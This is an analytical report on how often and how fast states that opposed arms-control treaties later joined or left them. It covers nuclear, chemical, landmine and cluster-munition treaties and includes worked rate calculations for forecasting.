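Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened suspected sites and handed over more than 10,000 documents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. Syria had declared 26 sites in 2013, and Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that inspectors now suspect more than 100 others. In May 2026 the OPCW said it had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). L'Orient Today's *Syria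 begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reports that Syria has started destroying the remnants.

After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, Libya's new authorities declared mustard gas shells that the old government had hidden from inspectors.

Joining still had some value in Syria because it removed most of the known stockpile within a year, during a civil war, and gave inspectors the legal basis to investigate what remained. It did not stop the government from using chemical weapons, and the members' strongest formal penalty made cooperation worse. Syria should count as having joined in 2013, with the violations in the notes column, and forecasters should estimate the chance that a state joins separately from the chance that it complies.

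States that joined without being threatened have also been accused of breaches. In March 2018, six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

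## The record on nuclear weapons

The major powers agreed to scrap their chemical weapons but have never agreed to give up their nuclear ones. France and China are the only major powers that joined a nuclear treaty after first opposing it. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let both keep their nuclear weapons.

The table gives each major power's position on four nuclear treaties. For states that have not joined a treaty, the last column shows what they would give up by joining. A test ban takes away no weapons, but it makes new designs harder to develop, so the table lists this as the loss of a future option.

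| Treaty | Major power | Position at opening | Joined | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United Kingdom | Supporter | 1968 | Nothing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | Lead drafters | 1970 | Nothing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | France | Abstained, refused to sign | 1992 | Nothing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | China | Denounced it | 1992 | Nothing |
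| 1963 test ban | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | Wrote it | 1963 | Option |
| 1963 test ban | France, China | Refused to sign | Holdouts | Option |
| 1996 test ban | France, United Kingdom | Signed | 1998 | Option |
| 1996 test ban | Russia | Signed | 2000, withdrew 2023 | Option |
| 1996 test ban | United States, China | Signed | Holdouts | Option |
| 2017 prohibition | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France | Voted against the talks and boycotted them | Holdouts | Weapon |
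| 2017 prohibition | China | Abstained on the talks and boycotted them | Holdout | Weapon |

### How France and China came to join

France abstained in the 1968 UN vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its delegate said that France would not sign but would behave exactly like the states that did. President de Gaulle's government objected that the treaty disarmed nobody and only stopped other countries from getting the weapons the superpowers already had. The Chinese government in Beijing, which had no UN seat, publicly rejected the treaty as a fraud that protected the American and Soviet nuclear monopoly. China therefore counts as an early opponent, along with the 25 states that voted against the treaty or abstained. Of these 26 states, 25 (96%) have since joined.

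Both governments moved towards the treaty long before they joined. France kept its promise loosely. In the mid-1970s it agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium, and American pressure helped end both deals. China had welcomed the idea of more nuclear-armed states in the 1960s, but in 1984 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and said it would not help other countries get nuclear weapons. France announced in June 1991 that it would join the treaty, China followed that August, and both joined in 1992.

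By then the Cold War had ended, and inspectors had uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme after the Gulf War. China also wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The treaty's first 25-year term was due to end in 1995, and only members could vote on extending it. These factors came so close together that nobody can say with much confidence how much each mattered.

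Joining required little of France and China because they had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, in 1960 and 1964 respectively, and so joined as nuclear-weapon states. Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, describes this as implicit permission to keep nuclear weapons for an unspecified period. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the explanations for joining into national security, international pressure, global norms, domestic politics and benefits that come with the treaty. The last probably fits France and China best, since members recognised them as legitimate nuclear powers and did not ask them to destroy any weapons.

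India's case supports this reading. It objected to the treaty on much the same grounds as France, but it missed the cut-off for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, so it can join only by disarming. The comparison with France is rough because India also had a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour, China.

### States that gave up a weapon or an option

South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It finished six bombs during the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them destroyed in early 1990. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme publicly in March 1993. By 1990 Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end its isolation as apartheid collapsed. Some analysts add that the government didn't want a Black majority government to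 inherit the bombs.

The coding rule records what a state had to give up on the day it joined, which can understate how much it disarmed. South Africa, though not an early opponent, had taken apart nearly all its bombs before it joined, so a strict coder would record that it gave up almost nothing. The notes column should record what a state held when it decided to disarm.

Argentina and Brazil gave up the option of building nuclear weapons several years before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and relations between the two countries improved. In September 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for nuclear tests. The next year the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites and agreed to let in the IAEA as well.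 Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, but joining mostly confirmed a policy that inspectors were already checking. The joining dates therefore make the change look four to seven years later than it was.

Cuba voted against the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and its government said it would not give up the right to defend itself with any kind of weapon. It joined in November 2002, two years after it abandoned plans to finish two Soviet-designed power reactors. It had no known weapons programme, so the option it gave up was mainly theoretical.

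After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia and joined the treaty in 1993 and 1994. In return, Ukraine received security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, which Russia broke when it seized Crimea in 2014. None of the three has a record of opposing the treaty, but Ukraine's example matters to governments considering disarmament today because Russia invaded it after it gave up the warheads.

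### The Indian test of 1974 and the pressure that followed

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called a peaceful test. Over the next 25 months South Korea, Italy and Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they had signed by 1970. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) uses declassified American documents to explain why. None of the three counts as an early opponent, because Italy and Japan had voted for the treaty at the UN, where South Korea had no seat. But all three were reluctant, and the documents show in unusual detail what changed their governments' minds.

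In 1969 President Nixon ordered US officials not to push other countries to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 1972 he told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that "Japan might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned". He wanted China to worry that Japan might build a bomb. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger privately repeated this message to Japanese leaders in 1972 and 1973, while the State Department officially favoured ratification. Opponents of the treaty in Tokyo later argued that the Americans did not really want Japan to join.

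Five days after the Indian test, Kissinger ordered a review of American policy. The test had at first made ratification harder in Italy and Japan. Some Italian writers called for an Italian bomb, and two senior foreign ministry officials tried to delay the treaty. In Japan, Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said the government was seriously reconsidering whether to ratify. Kissinger doubted that American pressure would work, but his officials argued that both countries were close enough to a decision that a threat to their supplies could lead them to ratify. Canada went further than the United States, because India's device had used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor.

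- **Italy:** American officials hinted that nuclear fuel, and credits for four new power stations, might depend on ratification. In March 1975 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the Italians that Canada would seriously consider their request for uranium only after they had ratified. Italy tried to get a waiver that would give it the same inspection status without joining, and its partners refused. It ratified on 2 May 1975.
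- **Japan:** American officials suggested that non-members would find it harder to buy nuclear fuel and technology. They also undid Nixon's advice, with assurances from President Ford and a formal message from Kissinger that the United States wanted Japan to ratify. Japan did so on 8 June 1976.
- **South Korea:** On 6 January 1975 Canada's foreign minister wrote that Canada would export a power reactor only if South Korea ratified. It did so on 23 April.

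Canada is a better explanation for South Korea's decision than the United States. Several scholars had credited the United States because a senator introduced a resolution on 7 March to hold up a loan for a Korean reactor, but O'Mahoney shows that a Canadian diplomat learned of President Park Chung Hee's decision nine days earlier, on 26 February.

The Italian evidence is also strong. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told his ambassador in Tokyo that suppliers had plainly made uranium deliveries conditional on ratification. The evidence is weaker for Japan, which was also negotiating inspection terms with the IAEA and might have ratified anyway. O'Mahoney doesn't claim that outside pressure was the only cause in any of the three countries.

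The threats worked because these governments depended on foreign suppliers for something they badly needed, especially after the oil embargo of 1973. They didn't work everywhere. Argentina was also buying a Canadian power reactor in 1974, but it got the reactor and didn't join the treaty until 1995. Even after South Korea ratified the treaty, Park kept a secret weapons programme going until December 1976.

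### The lasting holdouts and North Korea's exit

India, Pakistan and Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, are still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan long said that it would join if India did, but it ruled out joining as a non-nuclear state after both countries tested weapons in May 1998. All three would now have to disarm to join unless the members amended the treaty, and any of the five recognised nuclear powers can block an amendment.

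India also has less reason to join than it once did. After India's 1974 test, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. In 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, and Congress approved a nuclear trade agreement with India. India therefore kept its weapons and still got much of the trade that Canada and the United States had threatened to withhold from Italy and Japan.

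North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had promised to supply power reactors. Inspectors who arrived in 1992 found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret.

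On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that its 1993 notice had only one day left to run. Many members rejected this reasoning, but the membership never agreed on a formal answer, partly because a ruling either way might have made a new settlement harder. North Korea was not an early opponent, so its exit doesn't affect the joining figures. It had joined in return for reactors that were never delivered. It is the only state that has announced its withdrawal, and it went on to build a nuclear arsenal, testing its first device in October 2006.

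### The 1963 test ban and the atmospheric tests

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, but failed because they could not agree on inspections. Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, writes that the Americans cut their demand from about twenty on-site inspections a year to seven, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. In August 1963 the three governments settled for the partial ban, which needed no inspectors and let them keep testing underground.

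France and China refused to sign the treaty. China had not yet exploded a bomb and France had not yet built a hydrogen bomb, so signing would have made both programmes slower and more expensive. Smaller states such as Albania and Cuba also rejected it.

Neither France nor China has ever joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both eventually did what it required. France held its last atmospheric test in 1974 and China in 1980, 11 and 17 years after the treaty opened, and both moved their tests underground. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout in the Pacific. France refused to take part in the case, but in 1974 it said publicly that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and that December the court ruled that these statements were legally binding. China did not pledge to refrain from atmospheric testing until 1986, six years after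 its last such test.

France and China never joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere, so a table of joining dates understates the treaty's influence on them. By the time they stopped, however, both could test underground, so they gave up much less than they would have by signing in 1963. It is also unclear how much the treaty influenced France's decision, since pressure from its Pacific neighbours, including their lawsuit, seems to have mattered more.

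### The 1996 test ban

Many governments support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but a few essential ones have not ratified it. The General Assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. Of these eight early opponents, at least four have ratified: Libya and Tanzania in 2004, Lebanon in 2008 and Cuba in 2021. None of the four has ever tested a nuclear weapon. India, the only one of the eight with nuclear weapons, has not signed.

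India was once one of the test ban's strongest supporters. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954, and India welcomed the start of negotiations forty years later. Mistry dates India's change of position to May 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without getting a disarmament deadline from the nuclear powers. India then asked for the test ban to include such a deadline and to prohibit laboratory experiments that would let those powers keep improving their weapons. Most non-aligned states made similar demands but still signed the treaty.

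In June 1996 India announced that it would not sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Eight days later negotiators introduced the clause that makes entry into force depend on 44 named states, including India. India saw this as an attempt to force it into a treaty it had rejected, and feared that sanctions might follow. An Indian election that May had also made compromise unpopular. India blocked agreement in the Conference on Disarmament, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where India said it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later". Two years later, after its own nuclear tests, India told the UN that it wanted to conclude talks on joining by September 1999. It still has not signed, so this statement deserves as little weight in a forecast as American promises to join the landmine ban.

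All five major powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened, so none counts as an early opponent. Britain and France ratified it in April 1998 and Russia in June 2000. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests or that the American arsenal would stay reliable without testing. China has not ratified it either, and many observers think it is waiting for the United States.

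In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though it remains a signatory. President Vladimir Putin had said this would mirror the American position, and the government promised not to test unless the United States did. The coding table lists Russia as joining in 2000 and leaving in 2023. It is the only major power to have reversed its ratification of any of the four treaties.

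Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states it names have ratified. None of the 44 has done so since Indonesia in 2012, and nine are now missing: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. The requirement was meant to make sure that the important states joined, but it has given each of them a veto for thirty years.

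Even so, the treaty has a better record on behaviour than on membership. The United States last tested in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none has signed. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five recognised nuclear powers all take the treaty to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. If American accusations of secret Chinese tests are wrong, the United States and China have mostly acted like members for three decades.

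### The threat of new tests

Those accusations now threaten the halt in testing. In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, since the Department of Energy is responsible for the warheads (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

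In early 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association says data from the treaty's monitoring stations and other seismic networks are inconclusive. A state can hide a small explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives to learn how to detect this kind of test.

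On-site inspections could help settle the question, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. Neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified it, which denies both the best means of checking the other. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Such visits would partly substitute for inspections, but either side could end them at any time. No country had openly resumed nuclear explosions by the end of November 2026.

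### The 2017 prohibition

On 27 October 2016 a General Assembly committee voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to begin talks on banning nuclear weapons outright. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, while China abstained (Amnesty International, 2016). The United States had urged its NATO allies to vote no instead of abstaining, and all but the Netherlands did. NATO members made up 27 of the 38 opponents. The others included Israel and the American allies Japan, South Korea and Australia.

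None of the 38 has signed or joined the treaty. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) lists only five European parties (Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See) and one European signatory, Liechtenstein, none of which voted no. The Monitor still classes all the non-European opponents as opposed except Australia, which it classes as undecided.

Abstainers have joined slightly more often than states that voted against the treaty. At least three of the sixteen have joined: Guyana, Nicaragua and Vanuatu. CND's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons signature and ratification updates* (2019), a list by a British campaign group, includes all three. If abstentions count as opposition, at least 3 of 54 opponents (6%) have joined in the nine years since the treaty opened. Nine years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened, 6 of the 25 states that had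 voted against it or abstained (24%) had joined. The newer treaty's age therefore doesn't fully explain its low figure.

The 2016 vote is still an imperfect measure of opposition. North Korea voted in favour of the talks but did not attend them. The July 2017 vote on the finished text would be a worse measure, because the boycott left almost no opponents to vote. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* gives the result as 122 to 1, with 1 abstention. The Netherlands, which took part because its parliament had insisted, cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained.

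What states would have to give up to join explains most of this record. Nuclear-armed states would have to destroy their arsenals, and allies under American protection would have to stop relying on nuclear weapons for their defence. *Why do states commit to the Treaty* finds that pressure from neighbouring countries makes a state more likely to commit, but only if it doesn't think joining would weaken its security. The Monitor counts 33 states that depend on another country's nuclear weapons, 29 of them in Europe. The war in Ukraine has made many of them value that protection more.

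Supporters reply that the treaty was never likely to win over these governments quickly. They aim to make nuclear weapons shameful, so that pressure builds over decades. The members closed their first review conference in early December 2026 with a joint declaration, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). South Africa and Kazakhstan, which once had nuclear weapons on their territory, are parties, but both had disarmed more than twenty years before the treaty opened for signature.

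### The end of New START

The largest cuts in nuclear weapons came through agreements between Washington and Moscow. Egeland points out that no state has ever dismantled a warhead as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. New START, the last of these agreements between the two powers, was signed in 2010 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, with inspections. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

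In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without inspections. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, leaving Russia and the United States with no binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

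Trump called for a new and better treaty and said that the old one was "badly negotiated" (DW, 2026). The American official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate" (RFE/RL, 2026). The United States wants limits that cover China too. China has refused to join such talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

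New START doesn't count as a case of early opposition, because both parties wanted it when they signed. But it shows that a binding limit can end without anyone formally withdrawing. Russia offered to keep the numerical limits without the inspections, while the United States let both lapse because a third country was not part of the treaty.

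## Calculating how often and how fast opponents joined

The eight treaties give 125 cases of early opposition, counting a state once for each treaty it opposed. By 30 November 2026, the state had joined the treaty in 43 of these cases (34%). That average is nearly useless for forecasting because it combines a treaty that nearly every opponent joined with several that almost none did, and it does not show how long opponents took to join.

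### From a share to a yearly rate

Two of the ten states that abstained in the 1996 vote on a landmine ban have joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so the simple share is 20%. To get a joining rate, we also need the time that all ten spent outside. The clock starts on 3 December 1997, when the treaty opened, and the Dutch government's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* gives the joining dates:

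- Belarus joined after 5.75 years.
- Turkey joined after 5.81 years.
- The eight holdouts have spent 28.99 years each outside, or 231.9 together.

The total is 243.5 state-years, where a state-year is one state spending one year outside a treaty. Two joinings over that total is a rate of 0.8% a year.

For a yearly rate *r*, the chance that a state joins within *t* years is 1 − e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. For example, a state with a 0.8% chance of joining each year has a 99.2% chance of staying out that year. Its chance of staying out for ten years is 0.992^10, or about 0.92, so its chance of joining in that time is about 8%. The formula gives the same answer, and over 25 years it gives about 18%.

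The table applies this method to every treaty, using the wider list of sixteen opponents for landmines. The 95% range covers the yearly rates that fit each count reasonably well, assuming that opponents joined independently of one another. The counts for the 1996 test ban and the 2017 prohibition are minimums.

| Treaty | Joined | Share | State-years outside | Rate a year | 95% range | Chance in ten years |
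|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 of 26 | 96% | 499 | 5.0% | 3.2–7.4% | 39% |
| 1963 test ban (France and China only) | 0 of 2 | 0% | 127 | 0% | 0–2.4% | 0% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 6 of 7 | 86% | 109 | 5.5% | 2.0–12% | 42% |
| CCW Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | 1 of 1 | 100% | 13 | 7.5% | 0.2–42% | 53% |
| 1996 test ban | 4 of 8 | 50% | 173 | 2.3% | 0.6–5.9% | 21% |
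| Mine Ban Treaty | 3 of 16 | 19% | 402 | 0.7% | 0.2–2.2% | 7% |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 1 of 11 | 9% | 181 | 0.6% | 0–3.1% | 5% |
| 2017 prohibition | 3 of 54 | 6% | 471 | 0.6% | 0.1–1.9% | 6% |

Opponents joined the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons at almost the same rate, even though the share that joined runs from 6% to 19%. Much of the difference in shares comes from the treaties' ages. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does differ from these three, since its range lies entirely above theirs.

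The figure for chemical weapons includes Libya, Iraq and Syria, which joined under outside pressure. If we include the years these countries spent outside the treaty but don't count them as joining, the rate of joining falls from 5.5% to 2.8% a year, and the chance of joining within ten years falls from 42% to 24%.

### Why a constant rate is doubtful

The assumption that states join at a constant yearly rate does not hold for the landmine treaty. About 62 states did not sign it before it took effect. Most of them were never opponents, but there are enough of them to see how the rate changed.

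| Period | Non-signers that joined | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 to 2003 | 17 | 5.0% |
| 2004 to 2012 | 10 | 2.8% |
| 2013 to November 2026 | 5 | 1.1% |

The rate could fall like this even if no government changed its attitude, because the most willing states join first and leave a more reluctant group behind. A forecaster who applies the whole period's average rate to the states still outside will therefore overestimate how many will join.

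Of the sixteen opponents of the landmine treaty, three joined in the first fifteen years and none has joined in the fourteen since. That looks like the same pattern, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If the early rate of about 1.4% a year had continued, there would still have been about a 9% chance that no more would join in those fourteen years.

The opponents of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did the reverse, joining slowly for two decades and then quickly in the third. Only 13 of the 25 states that voted against it or abstained had joined by the end of 1989, but 10 of the remaining 12 joined in the 1990s. At the average rate of 5% a year, half of the opponents would have joined within 14 years, but it took 20.

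The time until half of a treaty's opponents had joined may be the most useful single measure of speed. It was 20 years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 16 for the Chemical Weapons Convention and 24 for the 1996 test ban. Far fewer than half of the opponents of the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear weapon bans have joined. A forecast that several opponents of a new treaty will join within five years would need some special reason, because even where opponents eventually joined, they took much longer.

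### What to do with a count of zero

None of the 38 states that voted against starting talks on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has joined it in nine years. This does not justify a forecast that none ever will, because the data are censored, meaning that some states could still join after the period observed.

One approach is to find the highest rate that is still consistent with the record. If each of the 38 states had a chance *p* of joining by now, the chance that all of them stayed out would be (1 − p)^38. That falls to 5% when *p* is 7.6%, so a higher value is hard to reconcile with the record. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of cases, gives nearly the same answer (3 ÷ 38 = 7.9%). It also works for yearly rates: the 38 states have spent about 350 state-years outside, so the upper bound is 3 ÷ 350, or about 0.9% a year.

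That bound is above the landmine rate of 0.7%. At the landmine rate, between two and three of the 38 would have joined by now on average, and there would be a 7% chance that none had. So the record does not yet show that these states are more stubborn than the opponents of the landmine ban, although they may well be.

An upper bound is the most generous figure the evidence allows, so it is a poor best guess. A best guess needs a prior, meaning an estimate made before looking at the case in question, and the landmine and cluster munition bans are a reasonable source for one. Together they had four joinings in 583 state-years, or one in every 146. We can treat that as if we had already watched the 38 states for 146 state-years and seen one join. Adding the 350 state-years with no joinings gives one in 496, which is 0.2% a year, or 2% over ten years.

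The weight given to the prior is a judgement. Counting all four joinings and all 583 state-years, instead of scaling them down to one joining, gives 0.4% a year and 4% over ten years. Both estimates are small, but one is twice the other, and the record of the 38 states isn't enough to show which is better.

### The major powers alone

The next table shows what each major power did about the treaties it opposed. A dash means the state was not an early opponent of that treaty. The last column lists what joining required of the opponents, or of the major powers in general where no major power opposed the treaty.

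| Treaty | United States | Russia | China | United Kingdom | France | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | – | – | Joined after 24 years | – | Joined after 24 years | Nothing |
| 1963 test ban | – | – | Holdout, 63 years | – | Holdout, 63 years | Option |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | – | – | – | – | – | Weapon (United States, Russia) |
| CCW Protocol IV | Joined after 13 years | – | – | – | – | Option |
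| 1996 test ban | – | – | – | – | – | Option |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Holdout, 29 years | Holdout, 29 years | Holdout, 29 years | – | – | Weapon |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Holdout, 18 years | Holdout, 18 years | Holdout, 18 years | – | – | Weapon |
| 2017 prohibition | Holdout, 9 years | Holdout, 9 years | Holdout, 9 years | Holdout, 9 years | Holdout, 9 years | Weapon |

Opponents later joined the treaty in three of the sixteen cases. Two of those were France and China, which gave up nothing by joining. Without them, opponents joined in one of fourteen cases, when the United States joined the treaty on blinding lasers.

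| Cases counted | Joined | Share | Rate a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 of 16 | 19% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Without cost-free joining | 1 of 14 | 7% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Only where joining meant giving up a weapon in service | 0 of 11 | 0% | 0% (at most 1.6%) | 0% (at most 15%) |

No major power that opposed one of these treaties when it opened has later joined it and given up a weapon in service. The eleven cases add up to 187 state-years. Our prior comes from the other opponents of the landmine and cluster munition bans, which joined about once in every 110 state-years. Counting the prior as one joining in 110 state-years and adding the 187 gives a rate of 0.3% a year, or about 3% over ten years. Giving the prior its full weight of four joinings raises that to about 6%. So 3% to 6% per decade seems a fair starting estimate of the chance that a major power joins a treaty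 it opposed, if the treaty would take away something its forces already use.

The rate rises if we also count powers that resisted a ban during the talks but changed position before the treaty opened for signature. Britain and France did so on landmines, Britain on cluster munitions, and the United States and the Soviet Union on chemical weapons. Adding these five cases gives 5 of 16 (31%) where a weapon was at stake. All five changes came while the text was still being negotiated, and none of the other eleven cases has changed since the text was finalized. But the five come only from talks that succeeded, so 31% is the chance that an opponent changes position if the talks produce a treaty.

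Major powers also differ from other states in that their signatures are much weaker evidence that they will join. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), all 133 signatories of the Mine Ban Treaty have ratified it, the last in March 2025. For cluster munitions, 96 of 108 signatories (89%) have ratified, based on the Dutch government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* with Togo's ratification added. All five major powers signed the 1996 test ban, but only two have ratifications that still stand.

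### Why the pooled average misleads

The 34% figure for all 125 cases depends heavily on which treaties are included. Without the Non-Proliferation Treaty it drops to 18%, and without the 2017 prohibition it rises to 56%. If each treaty counts equally, the average is 46%. None of these figures is more correct than the others. The 2017 prohibition supplies 54 of the 125 cases only because so many American allies voted against it.

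Some states also appear in several cases. China and India each opposed five of the eight treaties, the United States four, and Russia, Israel and Pakistan three each. These six states account for 23 of the cases but only 2 of the 43 joinings. They joined in 9% of their cases, compared with 40% for everyone else. The landmine and cluster munition tables list 27 opponents between them but only 20 different states, because seven opposed both treaties. Russia's refusal of two similar treaties gives us less information than one refusal each from two unrelated states.

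Governments' decisions to join also depend on each other. Greece and Turkey joined the landmine ban on the same day by agreement, and the Arab opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention had all made the same demand about Israel. Armenia said in December 1997 that it would join the landmine ban only if its neighbours made a similar commitment (United Nations, 2025). The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reported around 2014 that Armenia had voted for the annual resolution supporting the treaty since 1997, but Armenia has still not joined. If the states in such a group tend to act together, seven cases may provide only as much information as two or three. The 95% ranges above don't account for this, so they are too narrow.

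Whether opponents later join also seems to depend more on the treaty than on the state. Cuba voted against or abstained on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1996 test ban and the landmine ban. It later joined the first two, and it joined the cluster munition ban in 2016, but it still refuses to join the landmine ban. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 24 years and has joined none of the other four treaties it opposed. For forecasting whether opponents will join a new treaty, the record is therefore closer to eight observations, one per treaty, than to 125.

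### How often members leave

A forecast about binding limits also has to allow for states that join and then leave. Like a joining rate, an exit rate can be calculated by dividing the number of exits by party-years. One party-year is one member spending one year in the treaty.

| Treaty | Period | Exits | Party-years | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | To the end of 2024 | 0 | About 3,830 | 0% (at most 0.08%) |
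| Mine Ban Treaty | January 2025 to November 2026 | 5 | About 314 | 1.6% |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | To the end of 2024 | 0 | About 1,320 | 0% (at most 0.2%) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | January 2025 to November 2026 | 1 | About 214 | 0.5% |

The first row shows that an upper bound can mislead. At the end of 2024, a forecaster could have used the rule of three to conclude that members left the landmine ban at no more than 0.08% a year, which implies at most a one-in-four chance of even one exit by now. Five of the treaty's 166 members (3%) then left. The arithmetic was right, but it assumed that members decide independently, and these five did not. As Abramson notes, Finland's prime minister backed leaving a month after the other four jointly recommended it, and all five gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025.

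The members that left also all border Russia. Eight members had a land border with Russia: Belarus, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland and Ukraine. Five of the eight (63%) left, and Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty. None of the nearly 160 other members has left. For a member that suddenly feels threatened by a rival outside the treaty, the relevant figure is much nearer to 63% than to 1.6%.

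The 1.6% figure is also a bad guide to the near future. If it still held, about two more exits would have taken effect between late February and the end of November 2026, but none did. It makes more sense to treat the five exits as a single wave in 27 years, which removed most of the members exposed to the threat. That implies roughly a one-in-three chance of another wave over a decade, though an estimate based on one event is very loose.

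Of the 43 opponents that joined a treaty, only Finland has since left. Because of its exit, 13% of the sixteen landmine opponents are members now, compared with the 19% that ever joined.

### How much the coding rules matter

The last table compares three rules for deciding which states count as opponents. The narrow rule counts only states that voted "no", the main rule was used for the figures above, and the wide rule counts every state that had not signed when the treaty took effect. A dash means that no cases fit the rule or that there is no full count.

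| Treaty | Narrow rule | Main rule | Wide rule | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 4 of 4 (100%) | 25 of 26 (96%) | 28 of 31 (90%) | 90–100% |
| Mine Ban Treaty | – | 3 of 16 (19%) | 32 of 62 (52%) | 19–52% |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | – | 1 of 11 (9%) | 16 of 88 (18%) | 9–18% |
| 2017 prohibition | 0 of 38 (0%) | 3 of 54 (6%) | – | 0–6% |

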